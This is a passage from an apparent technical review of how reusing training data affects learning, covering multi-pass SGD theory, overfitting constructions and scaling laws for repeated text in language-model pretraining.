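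Both parts appear in the earlier model with a single number $\theta$ and labels $z=\pm1$. If the training labels are +1, +1 and −1, gradient descent converges to 1/3, whose squared distance from the best value, 0, is 0.111. SGD with a step size of 0.1 fluctuates around 1/3 with a variance of 0.047, so its average squared distance from 0 is 0.158. A smaller step size reduces the fluctuation. In an overparameterised model, the fluctuation fades without a smaller step size as the weights approach an exact fit.

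SGD still needs less computation. For variances $v_i=1/i^2$, the bounds of Zou and colleagues imply that it takes about $\sqrt n$ times as many steps as gradient descent to reach the same excess risk, but each step computes one gradient instead of $n$. With 10,000 examples, SGD therefore takes 100 times as many steps but computes a hundredth as many gradients, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### How many passes are worth making?

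As in a single pass, $T$ gradient-descent steps of size $\eta$ learn about $1-(1-\eta v)^T$ of the coefficient in a direction with variance $v$, and noise adds about $s^2/n$ to the error per learned direction, where $n$ is the number of distinct examples. Reusing the data increases $T$ but not $n$, so the model learns more of the signal while the error from noise stays at about $s^2/n$ per learned direction.

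The table applies this to the hardest of the earlier examples, with $v_i=1/i^2$, squared coefficients $\sqrt i$, $\eta=0.25$ and 10,000 examples. The total signal variance equals the noise variance $s^2$. The entries are approximate, in multiples of $s^2$, and leave out the fluctuation error. The last column is for the same number of steps with no example repeated.

| Passes | Signal not learned | Noise fitted | Excess risk, reused data | Excess risk, fresh data |
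|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| 16 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.164 | 0.18 | 0.015 |

Four passes over the data are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much data. About 16 passes give the lowest excess risk, and 1,000 passes are worse than one.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, proved when this pattern holds. They assume Gaussian inputs with variances $v_i=i^{-a}$ and a signal $v_i\beta_i^2$ in direction $i$ that averages $i^{-b}$. After $T$ steps, the model has learned about $T^{1/a}$ directions. The signal it hasn't learned is of order $T^{-(b-1)/a}$, and the noise adds an error of about $T^{1/a}/n$. The two are equal at $T=n^{a/b}$, or $n^{a/b-1}$ passes.

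Lin and colleagues found that if $a\ge b>1$, $k$ passes match one pass over $k$ times as much fresh data, up to a constant factor, as long as $k$ is below about $n^{a/b-1}$. The model must have enough features that its size is not the main constraint. The table has $a=2$ and $b=1.5$, so the limit on $k$ is about $n^{1/3}$, or 22 passes for 10,000 examples and 100 for a million. At the best number of passes, excess risk falls as $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for one pass. Halving it takes 8 times as much data with reuse and 16 times without. In simulations with these values of $a$ and $b$ and 1,000 features, they measured exponents close to both predictions.

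Reusing the data does not improve the rate if the signal lies mostly in strong directions. When $b$ is between $a$ and $a+1$, one pass with a well-chosen step size already achieves the rate $n^{-(b-1)/b}$, up to logarithmic factors. Extra passes could still lower the error by a constant factor.

Stopping before the exact fit can help even when overfitting is benign. For variances $v_i=1/(i\log^2(i+1))$, the bounds of Zou and colleagues give an error from noise of order $s^2/\log n$ for the exact fit and $s^2/\log^2 n$ for well-timed stopping. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these are $0.11s^2$ and $0.012s^2$. Both predictors also lose signal of order $1/\log n$, so stopping early makes a large difference only when the noise is strong compared with the signal.

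### Why larger datasets bear more repetition

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, measure the value of repeating data with an effective reuse rate. If $K$ epochs on $n$ examples give the same test error as one pass over $n'$ fresh examples, the rate is $n'/n$. Both runs use the best constant step size. The rate is close to $K$ when $K$ is small, then levels off as $K$ increases, at a value that grows with $n$.

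Their clearest case has no label noise. Each input contains a single feature, and rarer features are also smaller. Feature $i$ appears with a probability proportional to $i^{-3.5}$, and its squared size is $1/i$. Two things limit what the model can learn:

- A feature that never appears in the training set stays unlearned, however many epochs there are. With $n$ examples, the features that appear are roughly those with $i$ below $n^{1/3.5}$.
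- A feature that does appear needs enough steps. Its variance is proportional to $i^{-4.5}$, so $nK$ steps are enough for $i$ below about $(nK)^{1/4.5}$.

Repetition helps until the second limit reaches the first, at about $K=n^{2/7}$ epochs for $n$ examples. Ignoring constant factors, that is 14 epochs for 10,000 examples and 52 for a million. A larger dataset contains more rare features, which take more epochs to learn. In simulations, the level at which the reuse rate saturated grew as $n^{0.279}$, close to the predicted exponent of 0.286.

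Yan and colleagues also study noisy regression with a fixed number of directions, each with variance above some positive level. In this setting, each epoch helps almost as much as the same amount of fresh data while the number of epochs $K$ is far below $\log n$. For isotropic inputs, the reuse rate levels off at about $\tfrac14\log n$, which is 3.5 for a million examples and 6.9 for a trillion.

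The gain in this case comes from the step size. In a single pass, a constant step has to be large enough to reach the solution in $n$ steps, and large steps leave more noise in the final weights. Several epochs allow smaller steps, which reduce the error until only the error of the least-squares fit remains. More repetition can't reduce that. With a step size that decays during training, one pass comes within a constant factor of the least-squares fit's error, so the gain from reuse has a limit that doesn't grow with $n$. The logarithm therefore comes from using SGD with a constant step, while the limit from unseen features would apply to any optimiser.

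### How a second step transforms the labels

In single-index models, reusing data can have benefits beyond allowing more gradient steps. One-pass SGD needs about $d^2$ examples to learn the target $z^3-3z$, whose information exponent is 3. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that taking two steps on the same batch can avoid this requirement.

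A single hidden unit $\sigma(w^\top x)$ shows how. Start at $w=0$, train on the correlation loss $-y\,\sigma(w^\top x)$ and take two steps on the same example. The first step gives $w=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$. The second adds

$$\eta\,y\,\sigma'\!\big(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\,y\big)\,x .$$

The label now appears inside the nonlinear function $\sigma'$ as well as in front of it. Expanding $\sigma'$ gives terms in $y^2$, $y^3$ and higher powers. With $d=1{,}000$, $\eta=1/d$, $\sigma'(0)=1$ and $y=2$, the argument of $\sigma'$ is about 2, because $\|x\|^2$ is about 1,000. On a fresh example, the inner product of the two inputs would replace $\|x\|^2$. That product has a random sign and is typically about 32 in size, so the argument would be only about 0.06 in size.

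The higher powers of the label can correlate with the hidden direction even when the label itself does not. For $y=z^3-3z$, the average of $yz$ is zero but the average of $y^3z$ is 324, so the cubed label has information exponent 1. After the first step, the weights have no measurable overlap with the hidden direction, but the unit's response to each training example already depends on that example's label. Dandi and colleagues call this effect hidden progress.

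They simulated this with 5,000 dimensions, batches of 15,000 examples and one ReLU unit. Two steps on the same batch produced a clear overlap with the true direction for the target $z^3-3z$, while training on a fresh batch at every step produced none, despite using more data. Both methods failed on the even target $z^4-6z^2+3$. An even target gives the same label at $z$ and $-z$, so no power of the label can correlate with $z$. Dandi and colleagues proved that gradient descent can't learn such a target in any fixed number of steps when the number of examples is proportional to the dimension $d$.

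An initial overlap does not guarantee a good predictor. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer network can reach low test error on any polynomial target with about $d$ examples, up to powers of $\log d$. Their method uses each batch for two consecutive steps before moving to a new one. The result covers even polynomials because some power of the label has an information exponent of at most 2 and the method takes many steps.

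The proof applies to training the two layers separately, with specially chosen activations and an extra averaging step. An experiment with an ordinary ReLU network of 1,024 units suggests that the benefit of reusing data is more general. On a target proportional to $z^3-3z$, repeated full-batch steps reached low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, while one-pass SGD did not find the direction even with more than $d^2$ examples.

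This gain is possible without reuse, because the one-pass method of Tsiolis and colleagues also introduces a power of the label. The 2024 results therefore show an advantage over ordinary one-pass SGD, but not over every method that uses each example once.

### Full-batch descent on a quadratic target

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied the target $z^2$ in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*. Transforming the label cannot help here, because the target is even and its information exponent stays at 2 or higher under any transformation. One-pass SGD needs about $d\log d$ examples to learn this target, although about $d$ examples contain enough information to find the direction.

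They found that full-batch training has no advantage if the model uses the plain quadratic. With the correlation loss and weights of length 1, gradient flow converges to the top eigenvector of the matrix

$$A=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

On average, $A$ has an eigenvalue of 6 along the true direction and 2 in every other direction. But the labels have no upper limit, so a single example with a large label can dominate the sum. With $d=1{,}000$ and $n=2{,}000$, the largest label is typically about 12. That example contributes an eigenvalue of about $\tfrac{2}{2000}\times12\times1000=12$ along its own input, twice the average eigenvalue along the true direction. The largest label grows with $\log n$, so no fixed ratio of examples to dimensions is enough as $d$ increases. Kovačević and colleagues proved that when $n$ is far below $d\log d$, the overlap with the true direction tends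 to zero.

Capping the quadratic at a constant $M$, in both the target and the model, removes the problem because no single label can be large. Full-batch gradient flow then needs a number of examples proportional to $d$ to find the direction. One-pass SGD still needs about $d\log d$ examples for the same capped function, at least with step sizes up to order $1/d$. With the squared loss and very small starting weights, full-batch gradient descent recovers the direction exactly, and gets close in about $\log d$ steps.

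The practical size of this gain is less certain. The factor $\log d$ is about 7 for a thousand dimensions and 14 for a million. The theorem requires at least a constant times $M^4d$ examples, and $M^4$ is 4,096 for $M=8$, the value used in the simulations. Those simulations succeeded with only 10 examples per dimension, so the true requirement is probably much lower than the theorem's. The results cover a single unit without label noise. It is unclear whether the gain would be larger for targets with higher exponents.

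### When the second pass ruins the predictor

On some convex problems, a second pass over the data can undo the progress made in the first. Vansover-Hager and colleagues studied convex losses that have bounded gradients but may have corners. With the usual step size of order $1/\sqrt n$, one pass guarantees an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. They constructed a problem on which, with probability at least one half, the excess risk after the second pass is a constant that does not depend on $n$, whatever the order of the examples.

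From the second pass onward, up to $n$ epochs, the worst-case excess risk after $T$ steps is of order

$$\frac1{\eta T}+\eta\sqrt T .$$

With 10,000 examples and $\eta=0.01$, the second term is about 1.4 after two passes, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the step size to $\eta=T^{-3/4}$, the best choice, gives an error of order $T^{-1/4}$, or 0.084 after two passes. One pass with the larger step already guarantees 0.01. Multi-pass SGD matches that only after about $n$ epochs, here 10,000.

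The construction has two parts. The first creates a solution that fits the training set but generalises badly. It uses a list of more than $2^n$ fixed vectors, and each example contains a random half of them. The loss on an example is high if the weights point along a vector that the example contains. Any given vector is missing from all $n$ training examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so at least one vector in the list is probably missing from all of them. Weights pointing along that vector have the lowest possible training error, but they give a high loss on the half of new examples that contain it.

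The second part leads SGD to this solution. During the first epoch, the main weights stay at zero while extra coordinates record the examples. By the second epoch, the record covers the whole training set, which determines which vector is missing. A small additional loss then moves the weights toward that vector, one step at a time. This cannot happen during the first epoch, because the weights hold no information about which vectors the remaining examples will contain.

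SGD with replacement behaves the same way once it has drawn every example, which takes about $n\log n$ steps. After $n$ steps it has not yet drawn about 37% of the examples, so this is consistent with the finding of Koren and colleagues that $n$ steps with replacement are safe.

Typical problems probably avoid such rapid overfitting, mainly because the construction needs corners, where a minute change in the weights can switch the gradient to a completely different direction. For smooth convex losses, the known stability bounds have no $\eta\sqrt T$ term, only one of order $\eta T/n$, which is 0.02 after two passes in the example. The exact worst-case rate for smooth losses is still an open question.

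The construction also needs about 512 dimensions per training example and a loss that lets the parameters store the data. Many modern networks are large enough, but ordinary losses are not designed to store examples for later use. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether linear predictors of bounded length can fail similarly, since uniform convergence keeps their training and test error close. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for a second pass, but it cannot be used to predict what a second pass does to a typical regression or network.

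### The deep bootstrap experiment

Nakkiran and colleagues made an early direct comparison of reused and fresh data for neural networks in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020). They trained the same architecture twice for the same number of steps, first with 100 passes over 50,000 images and then with a single pass over 5 million. To obtain that many images, they used synthetic ones resembling those in CIFAR-10. The test error of the first run can be split into the test error of the second run and the gap between the two.

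Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the two test errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other, even though one run had 100 times as much data. Results were similar when networks had to tell dogs from birds in real ImageNet photographs.

The agreement lasts only until the run on reused data has nearly fitted its training set, which the experimenters defined as a training error of 1%. After that its gradients are small and it improves little, while the run on fresh data continues to learn. In slides from a later talk, Nakkiran (2022) wrote the claim as

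$$L(n)\approx\tilde L\big(T(n)\big),$$

where $L(n)$ is the final test error with $n$ reused examples, $T(n)$ is the number of steps needed to fit them, and $\tilde L(t)$ is the test error after $t$ steps on fresh data. If $\tilde L$ falls as $t^{-1/2}$ and $T(n)$ grows in proportion to $n$, for example, quadrupling the dataset halves the final error.

By this account, a design choice can improve a network either by speeding up learning on fresh data, as larger models and shortcut connections do, or by delaying the point at which the network fits its training set, as regularisation and randomly altered copies of the images do. Nakkiran also mentions a later proof for kernel methods, but for deep networks the claim remains an empirical observation.

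The original experiments used clean labels, and the agreement does not extend reliably to noisy ones. In *Similarity and Generalization*, Fonseca and Guidetti (2022) repeated the comparison with fully connected and convolutional networks that judge whether two images belong to the same class, using handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. With label noise, the agreement broke down in every setting they tested, and the noise did more harm when the networks reused data. The regression table shows the same pattern.

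The choice of error measure can also hide the effect of noise. The 2020 comparison used soft error, the average probability that a network gives to the wrong classes. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. A network that gives the wrong classes a total probability of 0.2 on every image has a soft error of 20%, even though its top choice is always right. A network that is completely certain of every answer but misclassifies 20% of images has the same soft error.

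## Repeated text in language model training

Language models are the main case in which developers have had enough data to avoid reusing it. Such a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Its loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

Until recently, most developers made about one pass over their training text. When text is plentiful and computing power is the limit, a training step on a new passage takes as much computation as a step on a repeated one and usually improves the model at least as much, so repetition has no advantage. Some evidence also suggested that repetition was harmful. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly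 degraded the model.

### Too much text to memorise

Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which is far too small for most large language models to interpolate their training text. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter, so it could store about 0.18 bits per token.

To fit its training text exactly, with a loss close to zero, a model would have to store everything about the text that it could not predict. The law that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted puts this unpredictable part at 1.87 nats (2.7 bits) per token, even with unlimited data and an unlimited model. By this rough count, Chinchilla could have memorised at most about 7% of its training text.

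Newer models are usually even further from an exact fit. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected 257 models whose published reports give parameter and token counts. Among those with 1 to 10 billion parameters that use every parameter for each token, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter, including any repeats. Even if all the developers had made four passes over their data, the median would be 260 different tokens per parameter.

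But the supply of text is becoming a constraint. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for training grows fourfold each year. The rule used to size Chinchilla increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so four times the computing power requires twice as much text.

Huang and colleagues say it is common to train on the best sources several times. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that developers filter their text aggressively and repeat selected parts of it, and that specialised fields such as mathematics have much less text to begin with.

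Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model, was an early exception to one-pass training. Its developers trained it for 4.25 passes over a dataset of 106 billion tokens, so it had more parameters than the dataset had tokens. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 4 bits per token in the dataset, which is perhaps enough to fit the text exactly. Even so, its loss on held-out text kept falling throughout training.

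### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how the value of a token declines with repetition. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If a corpus has $U$ different tokens, $K$ passes over it are then worth

$$D'=U\Big[1+R^*\big(1-e^{-(K-1)/R^*}\big)\Big]$$

fresh tokens. Their fit gave $R^*=15.4$. A token is worth about 94% of a fresh one on the second pass, 82% on the fourth and 38% on the sixteenth. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times the original corpus.

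The loss then follows a standard scaling law with $D'$ in place of the number of tokens:

$$L=1.87+\frac{521}{N'^{\,0.3527}}+\frac{1488}{D'^{\,0.3527}} .$$

Here $N'$ is the number of parameters, with any beyond about one per 20 different tokens in the corpus discounted in a similar way. The constant corresponding to $R^*$ is 5.3.

Take a model with 8.7 billion parameters and a corpus of 44 billion tokens. The discount reduces its parameters to an effective 7.2 billion. Four passes are worth 164 billion fresh tokens, which gives

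$$L=1.87+0.174+0.165=2.209 .$$

With 176 billion fresh tokens, the parameters count in full and the loss is 2.193. The table extends the comparison.

| Passes over 44 billion tokens | Worth in fresh tokens | Loss | Loss with as many fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 billion | 2.306 | 2.306 |
| 4 | 164 billion | 2.209 | 2.193 |
| 16 | 466 billion | 2.158 | 2.131 |
| Unlimited | 722 billion | 2.141 | 2.033 |

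Four passes therefore give most of the benefit of four times as much text, with a predicted loss only 0.7% higher. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained almost exactly these two models, the difference was 0.5%. They also found no significant difference on language tasks between models trained for up to about four passes.

Later measurements also found that a few passes over the same text work almost as well as one pass over an equal amount of different text. Huang and colleagues trained a 778-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.095 with four passes over 12.5 tokens per parameter, compared with 2.088 with one pass over 50. But their fitted $R^*$ rises from 5.7 with 12.5 different tokens per parameter to 14.6 with 100, so repeated text remains useful for more passes when the corpus is large relative to the model.

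### When another pass raises the loss

Under the 2023 law, extra passes over the data can stop reducing held-out loss but never increase it. Muennighoff and colleagues saw held-out loss rise in some runs, and they left most of those runs out of the fit. They expected better regularisation to prevent the rise, and noted that one can stop training before it happens.

Kim and colleagues studied this problem with only 200 million tokens of web text. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, or seven per token, so it was heavily overparameterised. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training a 300-million-parameter model for too many passes over the data raised its loss. Making the model too large also raised the loss, even when they chose the best number of passes and learning rate for each size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

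Lovelace and colleagues propose a law that allows for such harm. It counts repeated tokens as fresh, then adds a penalty. In the simplest version the penalty is proportional to

$$z=(K-1)\,\frac{N}{U},$$

so it grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per different token. They fitted models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes. Even this one-constant penalty fitted better than the 2023 law, including on the data behind that law.

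Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested the same quantity by training each model on both repeated and fresh text. For models of 23 to 361 million parameters, trained without weight decay, repetition added about $0.0203\,z^{1.07}$ bits per byte to the loss. With 20 training tokens per parameter, four passes give $z=0.6$ and an extra loss of about 0.01, and sixteen passes give $z=12$ and an extra loss of about 0.29. In 21 of the 80 cases where they could compare directly, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

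When the corpus is fixed, larger models overfit after fewer passes, mainly because they have less text per parameter. With one billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found the lowest loss after about 15 passes for 127 million parameters, 6 for 511 million and 4 for 2 billion. When they increased the corpus in proportion to the model, the best number of passes on web text stayed close to 4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

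The order of the repeats also matters. Repeating each part of the corpus several times in a row, rather than once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Code could be repeated less than prose without harm. Developers often repeat only part of their text, so Chai and Xiong also drew half of the training tokens from a subset repeated eight times. On web text, this raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte for a model with 45 million parameters and by 0.022 for one with 1.2 billion. Both models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

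### Stronger weight decay lets larger models win

Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for the one with 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two larger models. The best number of passes was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

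With this tuning, larger models did better at every size. The loss closely followed

$$L=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The best loss without the stronger weight decay was 3.75. Without any extrapolation, the 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what they estimated the standard recipe would achieve with 2.09 times as much text. The gain from size is limited, because the formula leaves only about 0.04 to gain beyond 1.4 billion parameters.

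The result fits the earlier linear regression example, in which a tuned ridge penalty removed the peak in test error at the interpolation threshold. It also explains part of the rise that Chai and Xiong observed without weight decay. For a corpus of 500 million tokens, the loss in their fit is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and larger models in the range they studied do worse. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

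### Masked and altered text

Another approach is to alter the text so that the model does not see identical examples on every pass. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, randomly masked tokens in a second copy of each passage and added the loss on that copy to the ordinary loss. Training this way requires two forward passes per batch, but the finished model takes no more compute to run.

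The models had 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 million tokens. When added to strong weight decay, masking lowered the loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the largest, from 3.347 to 3.317. The loss fell with every random seed tested. The largest model also improved on six of eight measures of language ability. Strong weight decay had a far larger effect, lowering the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42.

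Xu and colleagues fitted a scaling law called SoftQ to express the gain from masking in terms of data. The law behind Chinchilla adds separate terms for model size and data, so it implies that a smaller corpus raises the loss by the same amount for every model. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a smaller corpus raised the loss more for larger models. SoftQ links the two terms to allow for this. They used it to estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens. Huang and colleagues also found that a law with linked terms fitted better than one that adds them, which had about three times the error.

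In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several augmentations by training a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. Without augmentation, loss reached its lowest value, 4.015, after 16 passes through the data and then rose steadily.

- Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, after 28 passes. Masking 15% gave 3.910.
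- Training on half of the passages in reverse order also gave 3.910, after 32 passes.
- Sometimes asking for a token further ahead, up to five places, gave 3.870 after 60 passes. This helped only when the next token remained the most frequent target.

The best combination used all three, with fewer random replacements, and reached 3.805. These gains are much larger than those from masking in the other study, probably in part because the baseline was weaker. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, whereas Kim and colleagues found 0.8 best for a model of that size. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain with stronger weight decay.

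### Smaller batches and repacked documents

Batch size can also act as a regulariser. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on one billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. The best batch size was about 64 sequences, while well-known models of similar size used 512 to 2,048.

| Parameters | Lowest loss, 512 sequences | Lowest loss, 64 sequences |
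|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Tripling the model from 474 million parameters gained almost nothing with large batches but gained 0.116 with small ones. Large batches eventually reached a lower training loss but a higher held-out loss, which suggests the noise in small-batch gradients limits overfitting. Batches of 16 sequences did worse than batches of 64 because the additional steps again lowered training loss without improving predictions.

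Min also rejoined the documents into new sequences on every pass, used the same weights for input and output tokens, and applied weight decay to those weights. For the largest model, these changes lowered the loss from 2.977 to 2.946. They also allowed many more passes, as the table shows. All three rows are for one billion unique tokens, though from different collections of web text.

| Training recipe | Best passes, 127–153 million parameters | 474–511 million | 1.5–2 billion |
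|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong, no weight decay | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Min, best batch size | 112 | 32 | 20 |
| Min, with the other changes | 240 | 80 | 32 |

In every row, the larger models reach their best loss sooner, but the training recipe matters at least as much as model size. A limit such as "four passes" therefore depends on the model and the recipe as well as the text.

Small batches make training slower, because it takes more steps and each must wait for the last, so larger batches are better when time is short. Min estimates by extrapolation that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion different tokens could need more than 20 years to reach its best loss with small batches.

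### Averaging several models

Training several models on the same text and averaging their outputs can improve predictions more than training one larger model. Kim and colleagues averaged models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave a loss below 3.43, the estimated minimum for a single model of any size.

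As more 300-million-parameter models are added to the ensemble, its estimated loss approaches 3.34, or 3.27 if each model trains for more passes with less weight decay. Those changes make each model overfit more, but the average of their predictions improves. If the size of each model also grows without limit, the estimate is 3.17. These limits are extrapolated from at most five models and four sizes. The standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble trained for this comparison, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters.

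The reason is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose a single model has an error of 1, of which 0.6 is shared by all models trained on the same data and 0.4 varies from model to model. Averaging four models leaves

$$0.6+\frac{0.4}{4}=0.7 .$$

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, studied a random-feature model with as many parameters as examples. They found that without label noise, the part of the error that varies between trained models grew late in training, while the part the models share stayed bounded. An ensemble could therefore usually train for longer before its error rose, but it could not remove errors that came from the shared data.

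They also trained small language models on 10 to 100 million tokens. At a fixed model size, loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes over the data, and larger models reached the minimum sooner. On 100 million tokens, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, using the same amount of computation.

An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but some of the extra compute can be avoided. Kim and colleagues used eight models to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original corpus. This model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size.

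### Where the studies disagree

The studies give conflicting advice on how to use extra computing power on a fixed corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the number of parameters. Their law implies that the computation used to train Galactica would have been better used on a 40-billion-parameter model trained for 12.75 passes. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes once the computing budget is large enough.

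They tested this by training the model that each law predicts to be best. For 500 million tokens and a budget of $2\times10^{19}$ operations, the 2023 law gives 950 million parameters and 7 passes, while theirs gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 19.3 for the smaller model and 17.7 for the larger. This is direct evidence for the larger model at that scale, but it does not show which law is better for a model as large as Galactica. Chai and Xiong recommend increasing parameters and passes at about the same rate until the loss stops improving.

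A second disagreement concerns the amount of text per parameter. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted models of 14 to 600 million parameters and found that repetition becomes a poorer substitute for new text as the model or the supply of data grows. Chai and Xiong found the opposite for data. In their measurements, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

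$$K=2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

passes, where $D/N$ is the number of training tokens per parameter. That is about 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 at 300.

They suggest two reasons for the conflict. First, they read the value of repeated text from measured one-pass losses, while the other study inferred it from a fitted law, where small errors in the loss can produce large errors in the value. Second, the other study used weight decay of up to 1.6, while they used none. Weight decay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues, whose law is also fitted, tuned weight decay and still found that repeated text keeps its value longer with more text per parameter.

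The best number of passes can differ widely between models of similar size. A 146-million-parameter model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens did best after 59 passes, while Chen and colleagues' 150-million-parameter model did best after 16. The two studies used different corpora, learning-rate schedules and weight decay.

Most of these experiments used models with at most about 2 billion parameters and a few billion different tokens, far below the scale of leading models. Many of the models also had less text per parameter than is now usual, so they overfit much sooner than deployed models would. At the current median of 1,040 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's formula gives about 14 passes, but their data only go up to 300 tokens per parameter.

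In an experiment closer to practical use, Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, an existing 3-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Smaller batches raised its average score on three mathematics tests from 30.6% to 34.5%, and repeating the text raised it to 35.8%. Averaging eight such models gave 40.6%, slightly more than the 39.2% from training one model on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Stronger weight decay did not help, although it had helped a lot when they trained models from scratch.
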